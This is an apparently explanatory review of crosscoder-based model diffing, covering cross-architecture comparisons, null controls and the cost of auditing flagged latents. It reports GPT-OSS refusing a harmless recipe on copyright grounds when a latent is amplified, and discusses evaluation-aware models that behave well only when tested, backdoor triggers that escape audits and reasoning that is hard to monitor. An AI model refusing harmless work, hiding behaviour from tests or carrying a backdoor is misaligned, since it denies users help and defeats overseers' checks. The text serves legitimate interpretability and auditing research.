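Between model families, the result can depend on which map the researcher picks. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports experiments that transferred a steering vector for refusals from a small Llama model to other models. With the paper's own mapping method, the vector usually worked in larger Llama models but seldom in Qwen models. For one Qwen model, another mapping method succeeded about four times as often. The same feature could therefore look shared or unique depending on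 the mapping method.

### Other ways to get a misleading score

The formula that Jiralerspong and Bricken give for translating a decoder vector may itself inflate the scores. A stitching map has the form T(x) = Wx + b, where b makes up for the different average activations of the two models. A direction is a difference between two activations, and in a difference the offset cancels:

T(x + d) − T(x) = Wd

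Chen and colleagues translate steering vectors with W alone. Jiralerspong and Bricken's formula is d′ = Wd + b, which adds the same vector b to every translated latent. If b is three times as long as Wd and perpendicular to it, d′ has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the intended direction, Wd. If the same is true of two latents whose intended directions are perpendicular to each other, their translated vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so they would steer Qwen in nearly the same way.

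The size of the effect depends on how long b is and on whether the code follows the formula. The published examples are compatible with a problem. Llama's latents for floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal time limits have little in common, but all three translated vectors made Qwen produce repetitive text about "the user". The repetition could also come from steering too hard, which often makes models repeat themselves. An error of this kind would affect both dictionaries, so the possibility casts more doubt on an individual latent's score of 5 than on the DFC's lead.

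The useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. In several of the examples, strength 3 changes little and strength 7 produces nonsense. If Qwen starts producing nonsense before the translated feature has a visible effect, Claude compares two unrelated outputs and rates their similarity as low. Trying 11 strengths reduces this risk, but when it does happen, the feature gets the same score as one that Qwen actually lacks.

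The other model may also represent the concept in a way that no single vector can reproduce. For example, it might use one direction for a political idea in English text and another in Chinese text. A linear map sends A's direction to a single fixed vector between the two, which may steer poorly in either language.

All of these problems make shared features look unique, but the score can also err in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, A had a new feature n that nearly always accompanied a shared feature s. A linear map trained on such data can send part of n's direction to B's version of s. If steering B with the mapped vector brings up the same subject, Claude may rate the effects as similar, and n would look shared even though only A has it.

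Finally, the filter for clear steering removes some latents before they get a score. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that it may wrongly discard features with subtle or complex effects. Someone reading answers to "What's on your mind?" would probably not notice a feature that makes a model slightly less candid about its mistakes, or one that matters only while it is writing code. The score therefore covers only features with obvious effects in casual conversation, and the discarded latents could still be harmful.

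### Looking for the feature with the other model's own activations

An auditor can avoid the map by building a direction from the other model's activations, as Chen and colleagues did for languages. To test a latent in A, the auditor runs B on passages that activate the latent and on similar passages that don't, then steers B with the average difference in its activations. If B then behaves as A does when steered, B has a usable direction for the feature and the latent is a false exclusive. For the floating islands latent, this test would probably show that Qwen has such a direction.

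If the comparison passages differ from the other passages in subject, the result will be a direction for the subject. For a latent about the Party's view of Taiwan, ordinary news reports about Taiwan would be a better contrast than recipes.

Failure is again weaker evidence than success. Gemma 2 9B's own vector for French worked on 9 per cent of prompts, but the vector translated from the smaller model worked on 69 per cent, so the larger model could be steered into French even though its own vector mostly failed. It therefore makes sense to try both methods and to call a feature unique only if both fail.

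### Null controls

The checks above test one latent at a time. A null control estimates how many exclusive latents the whole procedure would produce if there were nothing to find. For example, Bhatia and colleagues trained a shuffled crosscoder for their study of parliamentary language, which compared languages and periods inside a single model.

Each of their training examples was a set of sentences, one from each language or period, that were matched for length but were not translations of one another. For the null crosscoder, they filled every position in the set from the pooled sentences, so no position corresponded to a particular language or period. They kept the dictionary size and training procedure the same.

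Such a control was important because they had roughly 855 distinct sentences per period, which they reused to make 20,000 training examples, while the dictionary had 8,192 latents for most of their models. A latent could easily look specific to one period because a few sentences with unusual content happened to come from that period.

A crosscoder fails their test if it has fewer than twice as many specific latents as its null, but they don't take failure to mean that the periods are alike. They don't report the counts, so readers can't tell by how much their own crosscoders passed.

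A factor of two is a lenient standard. If the real crosscoder has 300 model-specific latents and the null crosscoder has 150, the result passes, but up to half of the 300 could be artefacts of the same kind. With a factor of ten, at most about a tenth could be.

Nobody seems to have settled how to apply the idea to two models. Activations from models with different architectures can't be pooled because they belong to different spaces. With a base model and its fine-tune, a researcher could randomly swap the two activations on each token, but a feature that only the fine-tune has would then appear in one position on about half of its tokens and in the other position on the rest. The null crosscoder could represent that feature with two exclusive latents, one for each position. Real differences between the models would then raise the null count above the count from the unswapped data, and the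 rule would reject a correct result.

A better null would compare two models that differ in no way the auditor cares about. The identical copies that Kassem and colleagues compared are too easy a test. Two fine-tunes of one base model, trained on random halves of the same data, would be more realistic. For comparisons across architectures, the equivalent is a pair of models trained on the same data from different random initializations, but training such a pair takes a lot of compute at the sizes auditors deal with.

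Counting latents also doesn't work for a DFC, because its reserved sets have a fixed size. The useful comparison is between the number of reserved latents that pass the later checks in the real run and the number that pass in the null run.

### The order of the checks

Steering is the expensive part. The exclusivity score needs 66 generated answers per latent, from two models, three prompts and 11 strengths. For the 9,262 interpretable reserved latents in the Llama and Qwen comparison, that would come to about 610,000 answers before any rating. It makes sense to start with checks that cover the whole dictionary and to save generated text for the latents that remain:

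| Order | Check | Error it catches | What it can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Null control | A split that training produces without any real difference | Can't identify which latents are false |
| 2 | Search for a latent on the other side that is active on the same tokens | Copies of one shared concept in both exclusive sets | Misses copies spread over several latents |
| 3 | Latent Scaling, if the models share an activation space | Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling | Passes old features used in new contexts |
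| 4 | Steering the model that has the latent | Latents with no visible effect | Discards features with subtle effects |
| 5 | Steering the other model through a linear map | Shared features that the map can carry | Passes shared features that it can't carry |
| 6 | Steering the other model with a direction built from its own activations | Shared features that the map missed | Passes concepts without a usable direction |
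| 7 | Asking both models relevant questions without steering | Unique directions that make no difference to behaviour | Misses behaviour that the questions don't trigger |

A latent that passes all seven checks supports Jiralerspong and Bricken's claim that one model has a direction with no known counterpart in the other and that the two models behave differently. None of the checks can find an exclusive feature that was never flagged. Steps 4 and 5 can also add to the misses by discarding a real difference because its effect is faint or because the map wrongly matches it to something both models share.

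## Comparing models of different architectures

A base model and its fine-tune usually have the same width, layers and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Each token then gives one activation from each model, and a researcher can compare the two activations number by number. This doesn't work for models such as GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, whose activations differ in width. Their tokenizers have vocabularies of about 200,000 and 152,000 tokens and split the same sentence in different places. The models also differ in depth, so it isn't obvious which of their layers correspond.

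A crosscoder can handle models of different widths because each model has its own encoder and decoder, and the models share only the latents' activation values. Unrelated models also seem to have enough in common to share a dictionary, as Ognev and colleagues found with four language models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which adapters translated four models' activations into a common space and a single SAE learned 32,768 latents from them. On the same input, any two of the models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents. Some of this agreement probably comes from the adapters, which are meant to make the models' activations interchangeable.

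### Pairing the tokens

A crosscoder learns from pairs of activations taken at the same point in a text. To find these points in models with different tokenizers, Jiralerspong and Bricken go through both token sequences together:

1. They skip whitespace and special tokens.
2. They compare the text of the next token in each model. If it is the same, they pair the two activations.
3. If it isn't, they add another token to whichever side has the shorter text and compare again, until both sides contain the same text.
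4. They pair the activations of the last token on each side, discard any others and continue from there.

The example below extends one of theirs, with made-up token splits:

| Text | Model A's tokens | Model B's tokens | Activations paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | In | In | In, In |
| 1989 | 1989 | 198, 9 | 1989, 9 |
| Beijing | Bei, jing | B, eijing | jing, eijing |

For "Beijing", the procedure starts with "Bei" from model A and "B" from model B. Model B's text is shorter, so the procedure adds its next token, "eijing". It then adds "jing" to model A's text, and the two match. Pairing the last tokens makes sense because both models have read the same text by then, and a language model's activation at each token can reflect all the text so far.

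In a test on 1,000 texts, the procedure aligned 992 for Llama and Qwen, and 991 for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. Most failures were chats with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks and emojis. When the two sides never match, the procedure keeps the pairs it has found and drops the rest of the text.

Skipping special tokens may lose more than these failures do. In the Gemma comparison, many of the chat-only latents activated mainly on template tokens. Many template tokens are special tokens, so their activations would never reach a crosscoder trained on aligned pairs. A researcher could pair the tokens that end the user's message in each model's chat format, but Jiralerspong and Bricken don't report trying this.

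### Training settings and the choice of layers

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their dictionaries of 131,072 latents on 100 million pairs from the models' middle layers. Half of the text came from web pages and half from chat logs. They started with an average of 1,000 latents active per pair and lowered it to 200 over the first 5,000 of 100,000 training steps, so that latents could form before the limit became strict.

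They also rescaled the activations to give both models the same median length. If one model's activations were twice as long as the other's, its squared error would count four times as much and the dictionary would mostly describe that model. Some of Qwen's activations, especially on the first token of a text, were up to ten times as long as the median, so each could count as much as a hundred ordinary ones. The researchers left any activation more than twice the median length out of the loss.

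The choice of layers can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. The second comparison used layer 12 of GPT-OSS and layer 16 of DeepSeek. If GPT-OSS represents a concept by layer 12 but DeepSeek doesn't until layer 20, the concept will look exclusive to GPT-OSS. A linear map between the same two layers would repeat the error, so it would be worth checking flagged latents against several layers of the other model.

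### Translating persona vectors

If the shared latents paired unrelated directions, the dictionary would have no sound basis for calling anything exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the pairing with persona vectors, directions that steer a model towards a character trait. They found three in Llama, for being evil, hallucinating (inventing facts) and being sycophantic, using a method from earlier work that doesn't involve a crosscoder. They then translated each vector v for Qwen:

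1. They picked the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity with v. Call these similarities wᵢ.
2. They averaged the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors, using the similarities as weights: vᴮ = Σ wᵢdᵢᴮ / Σ wᵢ.
3. They rescaled the result to the length of v and steered Qwen with it.

In the published examples, the two models behaved similarly. Both became sycophantic with one vector and made up Nobel Prize winners with another. The evil vector made Llama dark and nihilistic, while it made Qwen manipulative and predatory.

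No single latent closely matched the persona vector for any of the three traits. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. The translation therefore had to combine several latents. For evil, these included latents for sadism, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. The ten latents for hallucination are more puzzling, because their explanations mostly concern formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists. Either those explanations are incomplete or the choice of latents matters less than it seems. Steering Qwen with an average of ten random latents would have helped to settle this.

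The check is good evidence that the shared latents translate some broad traits from Llama to Qwen. But it covers only three traits in one direction, and it gives example answers instead of a success rate. An average of ten latents can also work even if a few are badly matched. The check can't show that the reserved latents are really exclusive, because it doesn't involve them.

### The features they found

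From the two comparisons, Jiralerspong and Bricken singled out the following latents, all of which had the highest exclusivity score:

| Latent | Exclusive to | Effect of amplifying it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen, with a similar latent in DeepSeek | Defends the Chinese government | Answers questions more openly |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Asserts American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
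| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Sees copyright problems in harmless requests | Attempts to write the copyrighted text |
| ChatGPT identity | GPT-OSS | Brings up ChatGPT | No clear effect described |

Without steering, Qwen declined to explain the significance of 4 June 1989. Suppressing the Party latent made it describe protests and a military crackdown, while amplifying the latent made it say the government had acted to maintain stability. When asked which nation was the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama initially suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. Amplifying the American latent at half its maximum natural strength made it put the United States first in most of the fields it listed.

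Qwen also had narrower latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. When the researchers amplified each one and asked "What's on your mind?", the model produced unprompted statements in line with the Party's views. One answer described Qwen itself as the only legitimate government of China.

The latents' names are based largely on steering. Claude's explanation of the Party latent in Qwen mentions Chinese human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists, but not support for the Party. The latent may therefore represent a sensitive subject that Qwen has learned to respond to in a particular way. Llama very probably represents that subject too, so the response could be the only real difference. Similarly, Claude described the ChatGPT latent as references to OpenAI as a non-profit organisation or company, a subject that DeepSeek probably also represents.

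### Steering both models on 30 prompts

To measure each latent's effect, the researchers steered with it at a range of strengths on 30 prompts. Claude 4.1 Opus rated the answers from 1 to 5 for the behaviour in question and, separately, for coherence.

The Party and American latents did best. Amplifying either one steadily raised the rating for its ideology in its own model, and the answers stayed coherent. Suppressing the Party latent lowered the rating. The ratings hardly changed in the other model. For example, Qwen's rating for American exceptionalism stayed at 1 at every strength. DeepSeek's Party latent gave a similar result and had almost no effect in GPT-OSS.

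The GPT-OSS latents were less precise. For copyright refusal, the test prompts were requests for text from well-known works, such as the opening of a Harry Potter novel or lines from a Taylor Swift song. Suppressing the latent reduced refusals, but the answers became much less coherent and the supposed lyrics were mostly invented. So the latent affects whether GPT-OSS refuses, but suppressing it doesn't make the model reproduce the text accurately. Amplifying it on harmless prompts increased refusals. For example, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright.

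The ChatGPT latent made GPT-OSS mention ChatGPT reliably only after its answers had lost coherence. Asked about photosynthesis, for instance, the model kept repeating "You are ChatGPT, a large language model". That sentence looks like the start of a standard system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The latent may have more to do with that text than with how the model identifies itself.

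The lack of effect in the other model is weaker evidence than it looks. A reserved latent has no decoder vector for the other model, so the researchers must have translated it, presumably with the linear map used for the exclusivity score. That map can fail to carry over a feature that both models share.

They also steered on prompts about other countries to test whether the latents represented propaganda or national pride in general. When asked to describe Italy, the steered Llama described the United States. The steered Qwen began talking about the Communist Party in answers about other countries' controversies. These results make it unlikely that the latents represent national pride in general, but a latent that represents the United States only as a topic could also make Llama describe it when asked about Italy. The 30 rated prompts are better evidence that Llama's latent also promotes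 praise, because they were already about the United States.

### What the researchers expected to find

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find the political latents. Earlier research had shown that a DeepSeek model refused questions on topics sensitive to the Party, and Anthropic's blog post gives this as the motivation for comparing Llama with Qwen. Oddly, the same post presents the Party latent as the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary testing can miss. The dictionary was trained without labels, but the researchers knew which of its thousands of latents would interest them.

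Copyright refusal in GPT-OSS is a better example, because the researchers say they didn't know about this difference beforehand. It was also easy to confirm without steering, since GPT-OSS often refuses requests for copyrighted text that DeepSeek readily attempts. Asking both models for song lyrics could have revealed the difference without a crosscoder, but the latent gave the researchers a reason to check.

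The DeepSeek model may have inherited its Party latent from Qwen, since DeepSeek made it by further training the base version of Qwen3-8B on the outputs of its larger R1 model. Finding the latent in both models therefore shows that the method can give consistent results on related models, but not that two developers arrived at the same feature separately. The comparisons also don't show whether any of these behaviours came from a deliberate decision or from the training data, and the researchers make no claim about their origin.

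### The same search with a standard crosscoder

The standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen had two latents related to the political findings. One leaned towards Qwen and concerned authoritarian governments and censorship, particularly in China and North Korea. The other leaned towards Llama and concerned partisan language in American politics, but not American exceptionalism.

They ranked only 1,898th and 6,063rd by relative decoder norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that an auditor who examined only the 1,310 most lopsided latents, the number the smallest DFC reserved for each model, would have missed both. But the main DFC reserved about 6,550 latents for each model, and the same number of top-ranked latents from the standard crosscoder would have included both. The DFC's clearer advantage is that it found the narrower latents and American exceptionalism, though the researchers trained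 the standard crosscoder only once.

### Results across training runs

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen, one with 1 per cent of the dictionary reserved for each model, one with 3 per cent, and three with 5 per cent that differed only in their random seeds:

| Subject of the latent | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved, three runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment | Found | Found | 3 | 5 of 5 |
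| American exceptionalism | Found | Found | 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending | Not found | Found | 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | Not found | Not found | 2 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | Not found | Not found | 2 | 2 of 5 |
| South China Sea | Not found | Not found | 1 | 1 of 5 |

Four other latents also appeared in only one run. They concerned Falun Gong, the origins of COVID-19, Native American history and conservative attacks on political opponents.

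Even the consistent results depend on counting loosely similar latents as the same. In one run, the closest match for the Party latent covers authoritarian governments in general, with a focus on communist regimes. In the run with 3 per cent reserved, the match for American exceptionalism is a latent for political rhetoric, including strong claims about American achievements. Comparing when the latents are active, or steering with each one, would show more reliably whether the runs had found the same thing.

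Dictionaries of this kind normally vary somewhat between training runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same dictionary, apart from trivial changes such as the order of its entries. It contrasts SAEs with older dictionary-learning algorithms, which are often identifiable but too slow for the amounts of data that language models require.

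Combining several runs should therefore find more exclusive features. A latent that appears in two-thirds of runs has about a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once in three runs, and one that appears in a third of runs has about a 70 per cent chance. But these rates are probably too high for exclusive features in general, because the table includes only features that at least one run found. Each extra run would also add its own false exclusives.

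### The other exclusive latents

Most of the latents in the reserved sets don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, as Jiralerspong and Bricken say. Their appendix includes a random sample of latents with the highest exclusivity score. The Llama latents are about things like hiking trails, severe winter weather and travel advice. The Qwen latents are about things like leap years, installing software on Linux, dowries and the phrase "building materials". Presumably both models can write about all of these.

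The latents that Claude flagged as potentially harmful also mostly concern subjects common to both models:

| Subject | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 | 29 | 41 |
| Sexual content | 46 | 141 | 33 | 44 |
| Hacking | 51 | 35 | 25 | 46 |
| Everything else | 94 | 79 | 98 | 145 |
| Total flagged | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |

Llama has three times as many flagged latents for sexual content as Qwen, but it may not represent three times as many concepts, because a dictionary can split one concept into several latents.

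The political latents have no obvious copies in the other model's reserved set. The researchers found no latent for alignment with the Chinese government in Llama's set, and none for American exceptionalism in Qwen's. That makes the political latents more credible as real differences than the latents for violence or hacking, which appear in both sets. The five political latents with clear steering effects make up about 1 in 1,850 of the 9,262 interpretable latents in the two reserved sets. For GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, it was 3 out of 10,831, or about 1 in 3,600. Other latents may also reflect real differences, because the researchers examined only a small part of each set closely.

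### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense one

Llama and Qwen differ in developer, data and training as well as architecture. Chaudhari and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of architecture by training a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model and a dense model on the same text, about a billion tokens divided equally between scientific papers, code and simple English stories. Both models had five layers and used the same number of parameters per token. The researchers then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared latents on the outputs of both models' third layers. It explained about 87 per cent of the variance.

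| Group | Δ | Latents | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-only | Below 0.3 | 910 | 4% |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | 82% |
| Dense-only | Above 0.7 | 3,226 | 14% |

The latents did not form the three clear groups seen in comparisons of base models and their fine-tunes. The difference in architecture may not be the cause, because the gaps between groups in earlier work came largely from the L1 penalty, which BatchTopK lacks. The cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7 are much looser than the 0.1 and 0.9 that Minder and colleagues used, and the paper doesn't explain the choice.

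For the designated latents, the penalty ratios of 0.1 to 0.2 from earlier work also led to too many active latents and poor reconstructions, and a ratio of about 0.7 worked better. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that separately trained models differ more, so they need a stronger penalty. A more specific explanation is that the designated latents' tied decoder vectors seldom fit both models well, because the models have no common axes. With a low penalty, many such latents can be active while contributing little.

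Some of the other shared latents had decoder vectors pointing in almost exactly opposite directions. With unrelated axes, cosines should be near 0 and would hardly ever be near −1 by chance. The paper doesn't explain these cases, which could indicate a problem in the training.

### Does the imbalance come from the models?

There were 3.5 times as many dense-only latents as MoE-only ones. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE has fewer, more specialised features, while the dense model spreads information over broader ones. Their data on activation rates fits this poorly, because specialised features should be active rarely, but the MoE-only latents were active more often than shared ones, and the dense-only latents less often.

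Because features compete for dictionary entries, some MoE-only latents may each represent several features. In their update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues linked high activation rates in exclusive latents to this kind of sharing. If it happened here, the 910 MoE-only latents could represent far more than 910 features. But the competition should affect both models, so it can't explain the imbalance by itself.

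A difference in the scale of the two models' activations could skew which latents count as unique to one model, and the paper doesn't mention normalising the activations. If the dense model's activations were 1.3 times as large as the MoE's, a latent would need an underlying length ratio of only 1.28 to count as dense-only, but 2.17 to count as MoE-only. With equal scales, these cutoffs require a ratio of 1.67 for either.

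Larger activations in the dense model would also mean that reconstructing each of its features removes more squared error. Even fairly rare dense-only features could then get their own latents, while MoE-only features would have to be more common or share one. That would produce many dense-only latents with low activation rates and few MoE-only latents with high rates, which is the pattern in the data. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the pattern could still reflect a real difference between the architectures.

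The researchers also didn't examine what the latents represent, leaving this to future work. Normalising the activations and retraining the crosscoder would be a simple test of the effect of scale. The models are also small enough that training a second dense model from a different random seed, as a null control, would be practical. If comparing the two dense models also produced thousands of exclusive latents, most of the 3,226 dense-only latents would probably have little to do with architecture.

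## What the method is worth to an auditor

Anthropic calls evaluations reactive because they catch only problems that someone has already written a test for. A diff first gives an auditor a list of features that appear in the new model's activations but not in an older model's, and the auditor then decides which of them could be dangerous.

The copyright refusals found in GPT-OSS-20B show that a diff can reveal unexpected behavior, though refusing to print song lyrics poses little danger.

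The method saves an auditor less work than Anthropic's analogy with software suggests. In that example, a programmer reviews only the 50 changed lines in a program of a million, or 0.005 per cent. The main DFC reserves 5 per cent of its dictionary for each model, a thousand times that share. A software diff also shows exactly the lines that changed, whereas a crosscoder misses some features unique to one model and wrongly marks some shared features as unique.

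Anthropic is more cautious elsewhere in the same post, saying the method is no silver bullet and calling it a "high-recall screening tool". Even the claim of high recall rests on the tests with synthetic data, because nobody has a list of the true differences between two real models.

### Screening and verifying 6,554 latents

Auditors can use a diff in two stages. They first screen with the dictionary to collect candidate latents, accepting some false alarms. They then verify the candidates with a series of checks, leaving the checks that take the most work until last so that they apply to fewer latents. Whether this is practical depends on how many latents pass each check.

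The main DFC reserved 6,554 latents for each model. An auditor who only wants to know what the new model has gained can skip the older model's set, but it is worth reading if the new model may have lost something, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

In the table below, Qwen is the new model and Llama is the reference. The first survival rate comes from Jiralerspong and Bricken's experiment, and the others are assumptions.

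| Check | Latents checked | Share kept | Latents left | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use and interpretable | 6,554 | 78.3% | 5,132 | 25,000 queries to a language model |
| No Llama-only latent active on the same tokens | 5,132 | 50% (assumed) | 2,566 | One pass over the activations |
| Clear effect when steering Qwen | 2,566 | 40% (assumed) | 1,026 | 84,678 answers |
| No similar effect in Llama through a linear map | 1,026 | 60% (assumed) | 616 | 33,858 answers |
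| No similar effect in Llama with a direction from its own activations | 616 | One third (assumed) | 205 | 20,328 answers |
| Review by a person | 205 | | | 103 hours |

The number of queries is 5 per cent of the 500,000 that the researchers needed to explain and test a whole dictionary. Each steering check uses the exclusivity score's three prompts at 11 strengths each, so it takes 33 answers per latent. The last row allows half an hour per latent.

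The steering checks need about 139,000 answers of 150 tokens each, or 21 million tokens, which is a modest amount of computing for a model of 8 billion parameters. If a query costs two cents, the explanations cost about $500. The reviewer's time is therefore probably the largest expense, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. If the search for copies removes only 20 per cent of the latents instead of half, the reviewer has 328 latents to check, which takes 164 hours.

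The checks also discard real differences. Suppose that 20 of the 6,554 latents mark real differences in behaviour, and that each of the five automatic checks keeps 90 per cent of the real ones that reach it. About 12 of the 20 then get to the reviewer, and the other eight are lost. The reviewer finds one real difference for every 17 latents reviewed, compared with one for every 328 without the checks.

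Sampling the rejected latents would seldom expose this loss. With eight real differences among 6,349 rejected latents, a random sample of 100 would contain 0.13 of them on average. A better test is to train a copy of the new model to have a known quirk, run the whole procedure on it and see whether the checks reject the quirk's latent.

Anthropic has not yet applied the method to frontier models. The steering checks would take more compute because a much larger model would generate every answer. A larger model probably also represents more concepts, so the dictionary would have to grow to avoid missing more of them.

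### Why an empty result doesn't clear a model

Training tends to fill a DFC's reserved sets whether or not the models differ. An "empty" result therefore means only that no latent passed the later checks, and a dangerous behaviour can still be present.

The comparison can miss a flaw that the reference model shares. Qwen and the DeepSeek model both have a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. If researchers had compared only those two, the concept would probably have been among the shared latents. The latents stood out because the researchers used Llama and GPT-OSS as references. A second reference model therefore helps if it comes from a developer with different data and training methods, though not with a flaw that every available reference has. A second reference also gives the auditor more latents to examine, because any latent that is exclusive in either comparison is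 a candidate.

The trigger for the behaviour may also never occur in the text used to train the dictionary. A rare trigger is nearly as bad. If it occurs at random about once in 20 million tokens, it will appear about five times in 100 million training pairs. The researchers treat a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, so even one that responded perfectly to the trigger would count as dead about 60 per cent of the time. Training on different text solves the problem if that text contains the trigger. Text written by the new model may show a new habit, as in the *Delta-Crosscoder* experiments, but there is no particular reason to expect it to include the trigger for a backdoor.

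The behaviour may also depend on a layer that the auditor didn't examine. Jiralerspong and Bricken took activations from the middle of each model. A feature that forms later won't be in those activations, whichever text or reference model the auditor uses. The auditor can train more dictionaries on other layers, but this multiplies the number of latents to check.

Some differences are present at the right layer, but the crosscoder leaves them in its reconstruction error. In Gemma, the part of the difference that the crosscoder missed closed as much of the gap in predictions as the part it captured. Text that contains more of the behaviour can make a feature common enough to get its own latent. A second reference model doesn't help with this, but a diff-SAE may if the models share an activation space.

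Finally, the new model may use an old feature in a new way, such as activating its representation of deception in ordinary conversations. A latent for deception would still look shared between the models. Training the dictionary on text from the new contexts may produce a separate latent for them, which would at least alert the auditor to a change. Using a different reference model helps only if that model lacks the feature, and even then the auditor learns that the feature exists, not that the new model has begun to use it differently.

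| Reason for the miss | Second reference model | Different text | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference has the same flaw | Helps if it lacks the flaw | No help | Search one model without a reference |
| Trigger missing from the text | No help | Helps if it contains the trigger | Search the weights for changes |
| Behaviour depends on another layer | No help | No help | Dictionaries for more layers |
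| Feature is in the reconstruction error | No help | Helps if it makes the feature common | Larger dictionary or diff-SAE |
| Old feature used in a new way | Seldom helps | May help | Compare when each model activates the feature |

An empty result is more reassuring the more often the whole procedure would catch a real problem. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and that the procedure never raises a false alarm. If the procedure would catch such a behaviour 30 per cent of the time, an empty result lowers the auditor's estimate only to 7.2 per cent. With a catch rate of 90 per cent, the estimate falls to 1.1 per cent. The model organisms in earlier experiments mostly had behaviours that came from narrow fine-tuning, so success rates from those experiments are a poor guide to which of these catch rates is more realistic.

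### Getting the activations

A crosscoder needs both models' activations on the same text, so an auditor who can only prompt a model through a website or commercial interface can't use one. If the new model is closed, its developer has to cooperate, but the reference model can be any model with public weights. To compare two closed models from rival companies, both companies have to take part.

The companies could do this without handing over their weights, because a crosscoder could learn from saved activations alone. If each activation has 4,096 two-byte numbers, the activations for 100 million token pairs come to about 820 gigabytes per model. Steering requires running the model, so the companies would have to do that for the auditor or provide access.

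Some outside assessors are beginning to get access of this kind. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements under which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. The checkpoints matter most for diffing, because an assessor who can run two of them with its own code can record the activations of both.

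### Diffing in real audits

Anthropic used model diffing in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how evaluation-aware behaviours emerged during training, according to Jiralerspong and Bricken, who cite the model's 2025 system card. A model is evaluation-aware if it recognises that it is being tested. Such a model may behave well in a test and differently elsewhere, in which case an auditor can learn little from good scores.

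Anthropic doesn't name the diffing method, so this is evidence that diffing in general can contribute to an audit, not that crosscoders can. Checkpoints from one training run share an architecture and an activation space, so Anthropic could have compared them with a crosscoder, a diff-SAE or a single SAE applied to every checkpoint, and each would miss different things. Anthropic also doesn't make clear whether the diff revealed the behaviour or whether it already knew about the behaviour before running the diff.

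Diffing is probably most practical for updates to an existing model. The earlier version is a natural reference, the developer already has both sets of weights, and changes matter to people who already rely on the model. Anthropic also recommends this use.

Auditors may also have to rely more on internals as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

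Lindsey, the first author of the original crosscoder note, says Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models into parts that people can understand, with the long-term aim of understanding the models fully. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. It wants to detect misalignment that a model doesn't express in words, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. Diffing suits the search for causes because comparing checkpoints from before and after a behaviour appeared can narrow down what changed. This doesn't require a complete dictionary of everything the two models share.

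### Comparing only the answers

The easiest alternative to a crosscoder is to compare the models' answers, which doesn't require access to their internals. Kempf and colleagues did this with 1,000 prompts and found one model's harmful financial advice, but missed another model's hidden assumption about the user.

Such a comparison can miss things partly because it uses so little text. If an answer has 300 tokens, 1,000 answers contain 300,000 tokens. The crosscoders for models of different architectures learned from 100 million, over 300 times as many. A crosscoder can also learn a feature that is active while a model reads somebody else's text, even if the model never acts on it. An output-only method can detect only what appears in the model's answers, and if a behaviour appears in one answer in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 answers contain no example of it.

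An output-only comparison finds only differences in behaviour, so an auditor doesn't have to show that a direction matters or that a linear map carried it correctly between models. It makes sense to compare outputs first and then ask what comparing the internals adds.

### Comparing neurons one by one

If one model is a fine-tune of the other, researchers can also compare their neurons directly. Each layer of a language model has a block of neurons called an MLP. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Fine-tuning changes the weights but doesn't rearrange the neurons, so each neuron in the fine-tuned model has an obvious counterpart in the base model.

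Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used this correspondence to study model organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. They looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour and built auditing methods that use the weights to search for it. They report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. In separate tests, the neurons they selected mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at spotting harmful text, but classifiers trained on labelled examples tended to do better.

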